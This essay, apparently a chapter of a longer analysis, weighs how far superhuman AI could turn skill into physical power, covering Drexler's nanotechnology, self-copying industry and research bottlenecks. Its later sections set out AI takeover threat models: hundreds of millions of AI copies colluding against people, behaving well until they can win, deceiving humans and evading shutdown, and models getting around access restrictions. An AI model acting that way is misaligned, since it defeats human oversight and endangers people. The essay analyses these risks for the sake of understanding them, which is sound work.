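Someone who could place every atom could avoid the flaws that weaken ordinary materials. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, proposed a way to do this in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked it out in *Nanosystems* (1992). In ordinary chemistry, molecules meet by chance in a liquid or gas, and chemists choose conditions that favour the reaction they want. In Drexler's scheme, a machine would hold a reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot on the object being built. The molecule could not reach any other spot, so most unwanted reactions would be impossible. This method is called mechanosynthesis, and a factory based on it would do atomically precise manufacturing.

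Drexler expected such factories to be extremely productive. A moving part a million times smaller can complete its cycle about a million times as often, so a factory full of such parts would produce a million times as much for its weight. He calculated that each device could perform around a million operations a second, with errors about as rare as those of a digital switch.

Even at a million atoms a second, one device would need about 1.6 billion years to assemble a gram of carbon, which contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. A useful factory would need an enormous number of devices working at once, and the only plausible way to get them is for the devices to help make more devices.

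Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a form of carbon, thought molecular assemblers were physically impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces an exchange of letters between Smalley and Drexler. Smalley had earlier raised two objections, which became known as "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". He argued that controlling a reaction would mean controlling every atom near it. The fingers doing this would be made of atoms too, so they would be too large to fit, and the atoms they carried would stick to them.

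Drexler replied that the design had no such fingers. When two molecules react, most of their atoms stay attached to their neighbours, so a machine only has to position the molecules. Enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without fingers. (An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a particular reaction, and a ribosome is the part of a cell that builds proteins.)

Smalley accepted the comparison with enzymes but argued that it counted against Drexler. Because enzymes work in water, he said, a machine that depended on them could not make anything unstable in water, and could not make silicon crystals, steel, copper or aluminium. If Drexler wanted enzyme-like chemistry without water, Smalley argued, he was relying on a vast area of chemistry that people had failed to discover for centuries.

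Drexler answered that the proposed factories would contain no enzymes or living cells and would instead use conveyors and positioning devices under computer control. Chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without water. If pressing two molecules together gave the wrong product, the designer could change the angle, the molecules or the groups of atoms around them, or choose something else to build.

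Smalley's final objection was the strongest. Pressing two molecules together will usually cause some reaction, but rarely the desired one, because the atoms have to move along a particular path and a mechanical arm controls only a few of their possible movements. Smalley had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

The exchange did not settle how long that list is. Drexler had a good answer to the argument about fingers, and Smalley overstated how much enzymes depend on water, since chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents. But showing that one design does not need fingers doesn't show that enough reactions exist to build a factory. Drexler relied mainly on calculations, and no one could test the whole scheme because the proposed tools were too far beyond existing ones.

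*Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a report by a US National Research Council committee at the request of Congress, accepted that Drexler's arguments for molecular machines used established science, but found them hard to assess because nobody had demonstrated many of the central ideas. A calculation can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to build it, a difficulty that GNoME's predictions later met too. The committee concluded that the attainable speed, error rates and energy efficiency of such machines "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and it called for experiments rather than declaring the idea possible or impossible.

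The committee compared Drexler's work with two other examples of speculative engineering. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an analysis of rockets for space travel in 1903, more than half a century before anyone reached orbit. Engineers have also designed space elevators with carbon nanotube cables, but nobody has come close to building one. Both analyses started from accepted physics, so a sound calculation alone doesn't show whether a new proposal will lead to a working machine.

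Experimenters had already placed single atoms by 2006. One group had used the tip of a scanning microscope to remove chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface, and another had used the method to put single phosphorus atoms at selected positions in a silicon crystal. The committee calculated that if chipmakers kept halving their smallest features every five years, they would reach atomic scale in about 40 years. But this progress was in patterning flat surfaces, which is much easier than building a three-dimensional machine.

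Errors are a further difficulty, because small error rates add up over the parts of a machine. The committee noted that simple self-assembly, in which parts drift together and stick where they fit, has no way to correct mistakes. Factories and living cells sort their parts and reject bad ones. Drexler's designs would also need to detect errors or keep working despite them.

The subject returned to prominence because Yudkowsky and others used "diamondoid" machines, built from diamond-like materials, as examples of what a superintelligent AI system could make. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), titotal, a computational physicist who simulates very small structures, reviewed the experiments and doubted that even a very capable AI system could develop the technology quickly. For the essay, titotal consulted Philip Moriarty, an experimenter at the University of Nottingham. In the LessWrong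 discussion, titotal stressed that the essay concerned one proposed method and did not claim to refute AI risk as a whole.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the example in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They concede that a physically possible technology can still be beyond the reach of the first AI systems that surpass people. Their best guess is that a superintelligence could develop the technology in their example, because they see the work as mostly thinking and expect the necessary experiments to be fairly short. They also write that their wider argument does not depend on the example.

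That guess is hard to justify from the history of the field. We know of no experiment that has built even a simple three-dimensional machine by Drexler's method, so there is no rate of progress to extrapolate. Much faster thinking would help a great deal if the main obstacle were working out a design. If the obstacle is finding out which reactions work on real surfaces, faster thinking would help mainly by reducing the number of experiments. Accurate simulations could replace some of those experiments, and better AI could plausibly improve simulations.

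### What living cells prove

Living cells are the main evidence for what molecular machinery can do, because they already build molecules according to instructions and copy themselves from simple ingredients. Algae a few thousandths of a millimetre across run on sunlight and can copy themselves in less than a day. Their ribosomes read instructions and join amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, in the specified order. Some proteins help to make other materials, such as bone and wood.

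Yudkowsky and Soares argue that cells set only a lower bound on what molecular machines can do. Evolution proceeds by small changes, each of which usually has to be useful on its own, so it cannot reach designs that need several changes at once. The nerve from a giraffe's brain to its throat runs down the whole neck, loops around an artery near the heart and runs back up, because that route was short in the giraffe's fishlike ancestors. Evolution is also slow. By their figures, a mutation that improves reproduction by 3% takes 768 generations on average to spread through a population of 100,000.

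Yudkowsky and Soares also point to the weakness of proteins. A protein is a chain with strong links, but much weaker forces hold the folded chain in shape. They suggest that this made proteins easier to evolve, because a small change to a loosely held structure often gives something that still works. A designer who didn't need to work through such small changes could use stronger materials throughout.

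Yudkowsky and Soares's most detailed example is an artificial red blood cell that Robert Freitas designed on paper in 1998. It would store oxygen in a tiny vessel of flawless diamond or sapphire. Freitas calculated that the vessel could withstand 100,000 atmospheres, but he planned to fill it to only 1,000. He estimated that the cell would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells. Assuming near-perfect strength is more reasonable for the vessel than for a cable, because a smaller object can more easily be free of flaws. But nobody can make the vessel, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the exact design might not work.

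These examples give good reason to think that cells are not the best possible machines, but it is much less clear that one machine could combine all the improvements. A cell repairs itself, finds its own materials and works in a wide range of conditions. A machine made of diamond might be stronger but unable to do some of these things, and the existence of cells doesn't show that it could do them all. To prove that a better machine is possible, someone would have to build one or at least test its essential parts.

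Cells also don't show how to build a molecular factory without already having one. The National Research Council noted that a bacterial ribosome, which has about 55 different proteins, can assemble itself in a test tube once all its parts are present. But other ribosomes made those proteins, and every cell alive today comes from an earlier cell. Drexler proposed using existing molecular machines to make slightly better ones, which could make better ones again. AI has since greatly improved protein design, which should help with the earliest stages of that plan. It provides little evidence about the later stages, in which machines would have to work with stiff materials outside water.

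The essay *grey goo is unlikely* examines the ways tiny self-copying robots are supposed to outdo living cells and finds problems with each. A robot that melted its raw material, as many 3D printers do, would fail because heat spreads too quickly at that scale. A robot that contained a rare element would soon run short of it outside a controlled environment, and even algae and bacteria often stop growing for lack of iron.

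The short doubling time of bacteria in a rich broth is good evidence of how fast a machine can copy itself, but not of how much of the world it could turn into copies. Some bacteria can double every 20 minutes. At that rate, the descendants of one cell weighing a trillionth of a gram would reach the mass of the Earth after 132 doublings, or 44 hours. This never happens because the bacteria run out of food.

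### How fast industry could copy itself

*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* argues that large self-replicating machines would have much the same practical consequences as Drexler's microscopic ones. An industrial economy is already such a machine, except that it needs workers, whom it can't manufacture. Its factories make the steel, motors and tools that go into more factories.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimated how fast industry could grow if AI and robots did all the work. The estimate uses US government tables from 2017 that record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. In a simplified example with one industry, $1 million of machinery can produce $800,000 of new machinery a year, after replacing what wears out. If all of it goes back into production, the stock grows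 at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year and doubles in ln 2/0.8 years, or about ten months. With many industries, the calculation finds the mix of steel, machines, power and construction that lets them all grow together as fast as possible.

The resulting doubling time for physical output was about a year, assuming AI and robots that can replace workers but no other new technology. Output now takes decades to double, mostly because four fifths of it goes to consumption and much of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. More factories would be of little use today, because there would be nobody to work in them.

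The estimate relies heavily on Binder's assumption that a robot costs $30,000 to make and replaces labour worth $30 an hour, day and night. At $720 a day, the robot would pay for itself in six weeks. But the growth rate is not very sensitive to the cost of robots. In a more detailed version, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, making both robots and computing ten times as expensive lengthened the doubling time for factories that ran around the clock, with normal stops for maintenance, from about 11 months to 18.

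Delays matter more as growth gets faster. If each year's output becomes useful machinery only after a delay of *τ* years, the growth rate *g* satisfies

*g* = *A*e^(−*gτ*),

where *A* is the rate without any delay. With *A* at 0.8 and a delay of six months, the doubling time rises from ten months to 14. Making the machinery ten times as productive (*A* = 8) would then shorten the doubling time only to about three and a half months, a fourfold improvement. Better technology therefore has less and less effect unless construction and delivery also get faster.

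Binder later looked for ways to go faster with current or past production methods. Robots don't need offices, and a machine that will last 30 years is a poor investment if the economy doubles every few months. Older methods would also help if labour were nearly free. Over the past seventy years, American companies have replaced labour with machinery, which slows self-copying because the machinery has to be made too. A steel mill with many workers and little equipment, like those of 1947, would become attractive again. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the doubling time with changes like these at four to eight months.

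Organisms double much faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the figures below for duckweed and the bacterium, and Binder gives those for algae and automated industry.

| System | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| *Vibrio natriegens*, a bacterium | less than 10 minutes |
| The fastest algae | a couple of hours |
| Duckweed, a floating plant | less than 48 hours |
| Solar power system designed to be copied quickly | about 10 days to a month |
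| Automated industry using the best known methods | 4 to 8 months |
| Automated industry using 2017 US methods | about a year |
| An economy growing 3% a year | about 23 years |

The organisms show that matter can copy itself thousands of times faster than industry does, but they produce only more organisms. Binder points out that algae cannot generate electricity for other uses or send energy over long distances. Organisms also don't set an upper limit on speed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that they cannot accept a large short-term loss to build something that would later let them multiply faster, as a company does when it builds a factory.

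A comment on *The Industrial Explosion* suggests growing many fast-breeding organisms, then transforming them into large biological robots, as a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. Another commenter, writing about Binder's work, estimated that a self-copying machine shop could double in five weeks if everything in it were a fifth of the normal size, since most processes run faster at smaller scales. The commenter said ovens and electric motors would not speed up in the same way. Neither proposal has been built.

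### What could slow an automated economy

Binder's one-year figure is for an economy that already consists mainly of heavy industry and robots, which the present economy would first have to build. Binder estimated that electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. An economy that spent half its output on consumption would double every 20 months rather than every ten or twelve months. One that gave up fossil fuels at today's costs would take closer to two years to double. Regulation could delay growth further, although Binder expects some countries to accept the robots for the wealth they would bring.

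Computer chips may be the weakest part of the estimate. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argued that a complex industry with long lead times might be unable to double its most advanced production every year, however much money it received. Binder replied that chips make up only a small share of the machinery needed and that manufacturers could build more capacity to compensate for delays. But a small industry can hold up everything else if nothing can replace its product. Binder had not investigated in detail and accepted that one of the broader industries in the tables could hide a bottleneck.

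The economists Jones and Tonetti build a model of automation around this kind of weak link. In their model all tasks are essential, and even unlimited output from some of them leaves total production finite. Binder answers that workers could move from automated tasks to the remaining ones. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. This argument is persuasive if the displaced workers can do the remaining tasks, but less so if those tasks need rare skills or machines that only a few companies can make. Even if Binder is right, a twentyfold increase is a little over four doublings, after which growth would slow unless AI had learned the last tasks.

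Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Binder counts physical output, such as steel and machines, and does not forecast GDP. Jones and Tonetti model the output of the whole economy, including services. Factories could multiply without a similar increase in services such as haircuts and court cases. Physical output is the more relevant measure for questions about industrial or military strength. Other sceptics expect AI to speed up growth, but by much less than explosive-growth theorists do. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* anticipates rapid scientific progress, but its forecasts are orders of magnitude lower than theirs.

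Energy sets a more physical limit, because a power system can grow only as fast as it generates the energy used to build it. Today's solar panels take about a year to do this, while *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes a system that would take about ten days. Most of the saving comes from using far less material. The panels would be thin plastic films, stapled to the ground and meant to last one year instead of 25. Better chemistry contributes little, because the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows, and decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio.

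Binder estimated that this system could double in ten days to a month, including the factories, delays and transport. The design relies on abundant robot labour and a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. One catalyst in its batteries would have to last a year but has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. The estimate covers only energy, so the rest of industry might grow more slowly.

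Energy would still limit factories that built with atomic precision. Yudkowsky and Soares write that Drexler's conservative calculations imply tiny factories that double every hour. Suppose such factories ran on sunlight and made diamond from the carbon dioxide in the air. Separating the carbon from the oxygen takes at least about 33 megajoules per kilogram of carbon. A sunny site receives an average of 200 watts per square metre, or 0.72 megajoules an hour, which is enough to separate at most 22 grams of carbon. The factories could therefore double every hour only while they formed a layer equivalent to less than about six thousandths of a millimetre of solid diamond. Beyond that thickness they would slow down, because the mass to be copied would keep growing while the sunlight per square metre stayed the same.

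An economy that had to store power overnight and send it across a country would grow more slowly still. Binder concluded that even an economy with advanced nanotechnology would then take weeks to double its energy supply, because its batteries and cables would obey the same physics as ordinary ones. Binder could not rule out a doubling time of several days if the economy could do all its work where the sunlight fell.

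## What stands between greater skill and greater effect

Most large projects include some step that greater skill barely shortens, so a skill can have more room for improvement than the results that depend on it. Suppose a project takes ten months, with six spent on thinking and four on experiments, deliveries and inspections. If the thinking took no time, the project would still take four months, making it only 2.5 times as fast.

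The general rule is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much extra processors can speed up a program. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. With *p* at 0.6, thinking ten times as fast makes the project about 2.2 times as fast. Going from there to infinitely fast thinking adds only another 15%.

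Duraisamy (2025) applied the law to science in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, arguing that even very powerful AI would mainly speed up the cognitive part of the work. Scientists would still have to collect samples from the ocean floor, raise the money for a $10 billion telescope and get safety certificates for aircraft.

Amdahl's law also applies to work done entirely on computers. The forum post *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* presents a hypothetical in which AI research consists of 200 activities. AI is vastly superhuman at 150 of them, moderately superhuman at 40 and hardly better than people at the other ten. If those ten make up 1% of the work, research can become at most 100 times as fast, which would still allow a century of research in a year.

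### How far the other steps can shrink

Amdahl's law treats the remaining steps as fixed, but good thinking can often shorten them. If better planning halved the four months of other work, the project with instant thinking would take two months, one-fifth of the original time.

One way to do this is to choose experiments better. Suppose that one of 1,024 ingredients makes a paint peel, and that it takes a month to see whether a batch peels. Testing the ingredients one after another would take about 43 years on average. Putting half of the remaining candidates into each new batch would find the ingredient in ten months. A faster method is to give each ingredient a different ten-digit binary number and make ten batches at once, one for each digit position, containing the ingredients with a 1 in that position. After a month, the batches that peel show which digits of the ingredient's number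 are 1s, and the rest are 0s.

No plan can do it with fewer than ten such tests, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 possibilities. A company with room for 1,024 batches could also get the answer in a month by testing every possibility at once, so the ten-test plan mostly saves equipment. To get the answer in less than a month, the company would need a way to predict peeling early, much as Attia's team predicted the lifetimes of batteries from their first charges.

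A simulation could remove the wait, but only if it is accurate. Programmers can simulate chess perfectly because they know all the rules, but they can't do the same for an organism whose chemistry biologists only partly understand. Researchers must check such a simulation against real organisms before relying on it. Genewein and colleagues call this need to test new ideas against physical reality the "Embodied Bottleneck". They doubt that a model trained only on science from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity, however much of that science it read.

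Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, criticise people who identify a bottleneck without asking whether it can be eased. For example, a sceptic may be right that clinical trials, rather than drug discovery, hold up new medicines. The next question is whether testing could go faster, perhaps through computer simulation or changes in regulation. As drug discovery speeds up, there is more to gain from faster testing, because trials take up a larger share of the total time.

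AI research is the most disputed case. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, AI companies are short of computing power for experiments, not of researchers. If so, a million extra artificial researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

How much they would help depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Economists often describe this with the formula

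*Y* = (½*L*^*ρ* + ½*K*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*),

where *Y* is research output, *L* is the amount of thinking and *K* is the amount of experimental equipment. Start with *L* and *K* both at 1, then let *L* grow without limit. If *ρ* is −1, output can only double. If *ρ* is −0.25, it can rise sixteenfold, and as *ρ* approaches zero the limit disappears. A small disagreement about *ρ* can therefore become a huge one about AI.

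*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* argues that in AI research, extra thinking can make up for a lack of computing power more easily than economists' estimates from other fields suggest. A software intelligence explosion is AI improving its own software faster and faster, and on this view there is a good chance that a shortage of computing power would slow it only in its late stages. There is little evidence either way, because no industry has ever had a millionfold increase in thinking without more of its other inputs.

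### One mind against a society

Grace doubted that a mind somewhat better than any person's would achieve much alone, because people get most of their power from accumulated knowledge and coordination. Grace imagined Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean because he has inherited the discoveries of millions of people, along with banks and communications that let strangers work together.

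Being cleverer than one's contemporaries has a much smaller effect. By Grace's figures, people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Income leaves out much of what a scientist contributes, but the figures fit Grace's view that a clever person can buy a bit more of the same technology as everyone else.

Grace's main example was the Manhattan Project, which took about 100,000 people several years, even with John von Neumann working on it. Grace argued that if a society needs 100,000 people to develop a new weapon, nobody should expect a system slightly better than one person to do so alone.

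The example combines two obstacles, however. The project spent more than 80% of its money on the plants that produced uranium and plutonium, and only about 4% on the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs. Many of the 100,000 people built or ran those plants. Even if all of them had been as able as John von Neumann, they would still have had to wait for the plants.

People can also use AI themselves, so Grace compared AI agents with people who have equally capable AI tools. An agent would keep some advantages. Developers might be unable to build an equally capable tool that isn't an agent. An agent can also use the final goal to guide small choices along the way, and it can use its abilities more smoothly than a person can operate a tool. Grace thought this smoothness mattered mostly for quick, frequent tasks. For example, being good at mental arithmetic may help someone buy cheaper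 groceries, but anyone making a large investment has time to use a calculator.

One commenter replied that if AI is better than people, two AI systems will beat a person working with an AI system. This is convincing where the person adds only delay, as in chess, but less so where the person contributes something besides skill, such as the legal right to sign a contract or a customer's trust.

A stronger reply is that AI need not act as a single mind. Grace accepted that AI systems would probably absorb humanity's knowledge and coordinate better than people do, which removes much of the objection. Genewein and colleagues define a superintelligence as a system that outperforms tens of thousands of coordinated experts working for ten years, and it could consist of millions of copies. That much expert labour is about what a society's largest projects use. For example, 30,000 experts working for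 ten years supply 300,000 person-years, as much as 100,000 people working for three.

Copies of an AI can also be made much faster than experts can be trained. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, and training that many people takes years. A company that already had artificial researchers could run 20 times as many within hours by taking computing power from other work. The copies could share what they learned directly, and an AI chief executive could in some sense talk to every employee, which would reduce the need for layers of managers.

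Having many copies of one model does not guarantee a good organisation. Human groups benefit from specialists who know different things, and it is unclear how far copies can provide this. If the copies share a blind spot, they will all miss the same mistakes. Some knowledge is also missing from the internet. Grace pointed out that a factory contains the results of its builders' thinking, which even its owner may be unable to write down.

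In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi deny that human-level AI would bring a "truly post-human bureaucracy". *Most AI value will come from broad automation* argues that fully automating research and development would require AI to work well with human teams, manage long projects and handle equipment. AI that could do all this would probably have taken over many routine jobs first, which would give people some warning.

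### Intelligence and power

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor drew a related distinction between intelligence and power, which they defined as the ability to change one's environment. Modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but knowledge and technology have given them the power to alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI's capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, but thought people could prevent those capabilities from turning into dangerous amounts of power.

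They would do this partly with ordinary engineering precautions, such as giving a program access only to what it needs for its job and shutting it off automatically when it crosses a safety limit. When a task requires superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can automate the fast part and leave people in charge of the whole system.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expected long delays between a new ability and its effects. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but this took more than two decades because developers could not safely let early versions drive as much as they liked. Electricity had little effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work.

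Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stressed in a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable. In their November 2026 statement with Bommasani, they go further. They call advanced AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and plan to measure progress towards AI that improves itself. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will. They want institutions to reform and societies to become more resilient, so that safety does not depend only on giving AI the right goals.

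They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This fits AI's record in 2026, when its most striking advances were in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. The rejections show what those agents could not yet do, but give little reason to expect a permanent limit.

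The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, had already disputed the original essay's premises in its 2025 reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that intelligence is too poorly defined to compare across species on one scale. The reply points out that the same is true of size. It is unclear whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet certainly is. This is a good defence of the word "superintelligence", though it doesn't show that intelligence brings power.

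In reply to the argument that adoption is slow, the AI Futures Project said that the boldest users set the pace and that individuals often don't wait for their institutions. Hospitals still had no good AI tool for detecting sepsis, but one study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. A doctor who asks AI for a second opinion gives it much less power than a hospital that lets it treat patients. The reply is stronger for AI companies, governments and militaries, the adopters that matter most in the group's scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their analysis.

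The AI Futures Project attributed the slow progress of self-driving cars to inefficient learning. Some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, so a system that learned as efficiently as a person would not need decades to learn to drive. One reader objected that teenagers may rely on evolved abilities for balance and movement, which would make them a poor guide to how fast a machine could learn.

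Efficient learning also doesn't remove the need to prove that a system is safe. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A new system would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash before its makers could be 95% confident that it was at least as safe (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). Such testing slows down responsible companies much more than attackers, who don't need to prove that their methods are safe.

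Narayanan and Kapoor had also said that people are near the limit in forecasting and persuasion. The AI Futures Project saw no reason for the limit to be at the human level, and compared the claim to seeing that the fastest person runs 25 miles an hour and concluding that this is the speed of light. It conceded that forecasting might have little room for improvement. The comparison is a fair warning against inferring limits from human records, but it gives no estimate of where the limits are.

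The disagreement about control matters most for catastrophic risk. Ordinary computer security assumes that attackers have limited resources and that defenders can trust their own tools. The AI Futures Project argued that a hostile superintelligence would make both assumptions false. Intelligence agencies already face a similar problem, so they vet their staff for loyalty as well as securing their computers. If the attacker's AI and the defender's AI both had their own goals, they might make a deal.

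This argument is strong once such systems exist and have wide access, but Narayanan and Kapoor argued that people can restrict access earlier. Those restrictions have to work against systems that can find ways around them, as OpenAI's models did in the Hugging Face incident. Even the AI Futures Project acknowledged that AI would face more barriers in industry, where it would need robots and converted factories, though it did not think those barriers insurmountable.

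### Where AI can practise inside a computer

How quickly skill produces results also depends on how quickly a system can get feedback on whether it has succeeded. The speed of feedback differs greatly across the four domains, and materials and manufacturing need separate rows.

| Domain | What shows whether an attempt worked | Time for one attempt | What limits attempts made at once |
|---|---|---|---|
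| Cyber offence | A copy of the target system | Seconds to hours | Computing power |
| Persuasion | People's answers and actions | Minutes for an opinion, months for a lasting change | The number of people willing to talk |
| Pathogen design | Laboratory work, though nobody can ethically test the full harm | As long as living things take to grow and respond | Laboratories, trained staff and safety rules |
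| Materials | A real sample | Often days to make and measure, but months or years to wear out | Laboratory equipment |
| Manufacturing | A working production line | Months or years | Money, sites and machinery |

Of the four fields, cyber offence is the most like a game. If each attempt takes an hour and builds on the last, a system can learn from 8,760 attempts in a year, and it can run many such series in parallel. Success is also easy to recognise, because a tester can see that an attack opened a locked file without understanding how it worked. That makes cyber offence less vulnerable to a problem Genewein and colleagues warn about, that AI progress could stall if nobody can evaluate work above the human level. The main uncertainty is whether the practice copy resembles the real target, which may have unfamiliar software and defenders who are on the alert.

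Improving at persuasion requires testing on people, and a company with a popular chatbot has plenty of them. The AI Futures Project put ChatGPT's use in 2025 at a few hundred million conversations a day. A company could compare thousands of approaches in an afternoon if it judged them by what people said at the end of a conversation. If it wanted changes of opinion that lasted ten months, it could complete only about one round of learning a year, however many people took part. What people say at the end of a conversation is also a doubtful guide to what they will do, as in the petition experiments. Testing on simulated people would be faster still, but it would help only as far as they reacted like real ones.

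In biology and materials science, a computer can score a design in seconds, but the score is only a prediction. A system that searches millions of designs for the highest score will tend to pick ones whose scores are too optimistic. Engineers can discover such errors in a new alloy by making samples, and a robotic laboratory can make many at once. Biologists cannot test the spread of a dangerous disease this way, so errors in those predictions could go unnoticed.

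Feedback is slowest in manufacturing, because some problems appear only when a whole production line is running. If a plant takes two years to build and each new design depends on experience with the last, a company can build only five generations of plant in a decade, however quickly AI designs them. Small pilot plants and accurate simulations could catch many problems sooner, and robots could shorten construction.

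## How small or large headroom changes a threat model

A threat that depends on building new kinds of factory would take years to develop, while one that depends on hacking might take hours. Threats also differ in how much skill they require. Some need only human-level skill in large quantity, some need a modest edge over an opponent, and some need ability far above that of any group of people. Sorting them by the skill they require shows which would remain if AI never did better than the best people.

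| What the threat requires | Example | If AI can only match the best people |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level skill in quantity | Thousands of competent break-ins at the same time | The threat remains. |
| A modest edge in a contest | Repeatedly outbidding or out-arguing rivals | The threat remains wherever the opponents are not the best people, or where speed provides the edge. |
| Ability far above any human group | Inventing molecular factories before anyone can respond | The threat disappears. |

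The same harm can appear in more than one row. Criminals could shut down hospitals by trying well-known weaknesses on thousands of them, or by using a flaw that no human team could have found. A harm can therefore remain possible even when the most demanding route to it is ruled out.

### When human-level skill is enough

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, argued in 2022 that AI systems no smarter than people could defeat humanity if they worked together against it. Karnofsky set aside the question of why they would do so.

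The argument starts from the premise that training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. If training takes 10³⁰ operations and one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 3 × 10²¹ a year, the computing power used for training could run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky's own estimate was several hundred million copies, which is more than a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money to pay for more copies.

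The estimate depends heavily on how much computing power each copy needs. If each needed 100 times as much, there would be 3 million copies. That is about the size of a small country's workforce, too few to rival humanity but still more than ten times the staff of Google.

Karnofsky argued that AI systems could be a threat without bodies, and imagined a huge, skilled population on another planet attacking Earth using only the internet. We would be right to worry, because it could hire or deceive people and operate machines remotely. Karnofsky also argued that people might not be able to stop the AI systems by switching computers off, because the systems would probably find some computers that were safe from shutdown.

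That reply works better for a small group of copies than for a large one. At the speed and power use of an H100 chip, 300 million copies would need about 30 million chips and 21 gigawatts, roughly the output of 20 large nuclear reactors, which nobody could hide. A thousand copies would need only about 100 chips, which fit in a room. A hostile population of hundreds of millions would therefore need people to keep running it, at least at first. Karnofsky expected people to do so, because the copies would do profitable work and mostly behave well until they had a chance to win.

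The crucial assumption is that the copies would be on the same side. If half of them worked loyally for the defenders, most of the advantage in numbers would cancel out. Karnofsky accepted that a balance of power is a reasonable answer to many frightening stories about new weapons, but thought it would fail if AI systems shared goals that conflicted with ours. So someone who expects very little headroom needs a separate reason to think that AI systems will not cooperate against people.

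### Many tries at the same thing

Large numbers also help an attacker who needs to succeed only once. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With a 1% chance of success per try, 300 tries give a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). When the chance per try, *p*, is small, it takes about 3/*p* tries to reach 95%, so an attacker whose lower skill halves *p* can make up for it with twice as many tries.

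Real tries are rarely independent, because they often depend on the same unknown fact. Suppose all 300 tries use one method against the same software, and there is a 10% chance the software has the weakness the method needs. If it does, each try has a 10% chance of success, and otherwise none can succeed. Each try still has a 1% chance overall, but the chance of any success in 300 is now about 10% instead of 95%.

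Defenders also learn from failed attacks. If the first try had a 1% chance of success and every failure halved the next try's chance, the chance of ever succeeding would be only about 2%, even with unlimited tries. Copies of one AI model probably make more similar tries than the same number of people would, because they have the same blind spots.

Correlation also makes the worst case worse. The average number of successes is three whether or not the tries depend on the same weakness. Independent tries usually produce a few successes, while correlated tries usually produce none but one time in ten produce about 30. A society that could cope with three failed power stations might not cope with 30 on the same day, so a threat model for catastrophes has to consider the worst cases as well as the chance of a single success.

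### A small edge in a long contest

An AI system that only matches the best negotiators has an edge over almost everyone it negotiates with. How much a small edge matters depends on whether winning once makes it easier to win again.

Suppose that two sides compete for 100 units of money or influence. Each round moves one unit from the loser to the winner, until one side has everything. If a side starts with *i* units and wins each round with probability *p*, its chance of taking all 100 is

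(1 − *r*^*i*)/(1 − *r*¹⁰⁰), where *r* = (1 − *p*)/*p*.

If two sides are evenly matched, a side that starts with ten of the 100 units has a 10% chance of winning them all. If it has a 55% chance of winning each round, that rises to about 87%. For a side that starts with one unit, the same advantage raises the chance from 1% to 18%.

The argument that slightly superhuman persuasion would be enough for an AI system to gain power relies on a similar effect. Its supporters point out that a few people have taken over countries, many after years of planning. An AI system could back several ambitious people, drop the ones who failed and wait for a crisis, so it would need less luck than any one of them.

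The usual reply is that power resembles an efficient market, because people notice when somebody is unusually successful and resist. The calculation above leaves this out, because the losing side plays every round the same way. Real opponents can change tactics, form alliances or refuse to play. In the quiz experiment, Claude's lead over human persuaders shrank with each question as people learned to distrust it.

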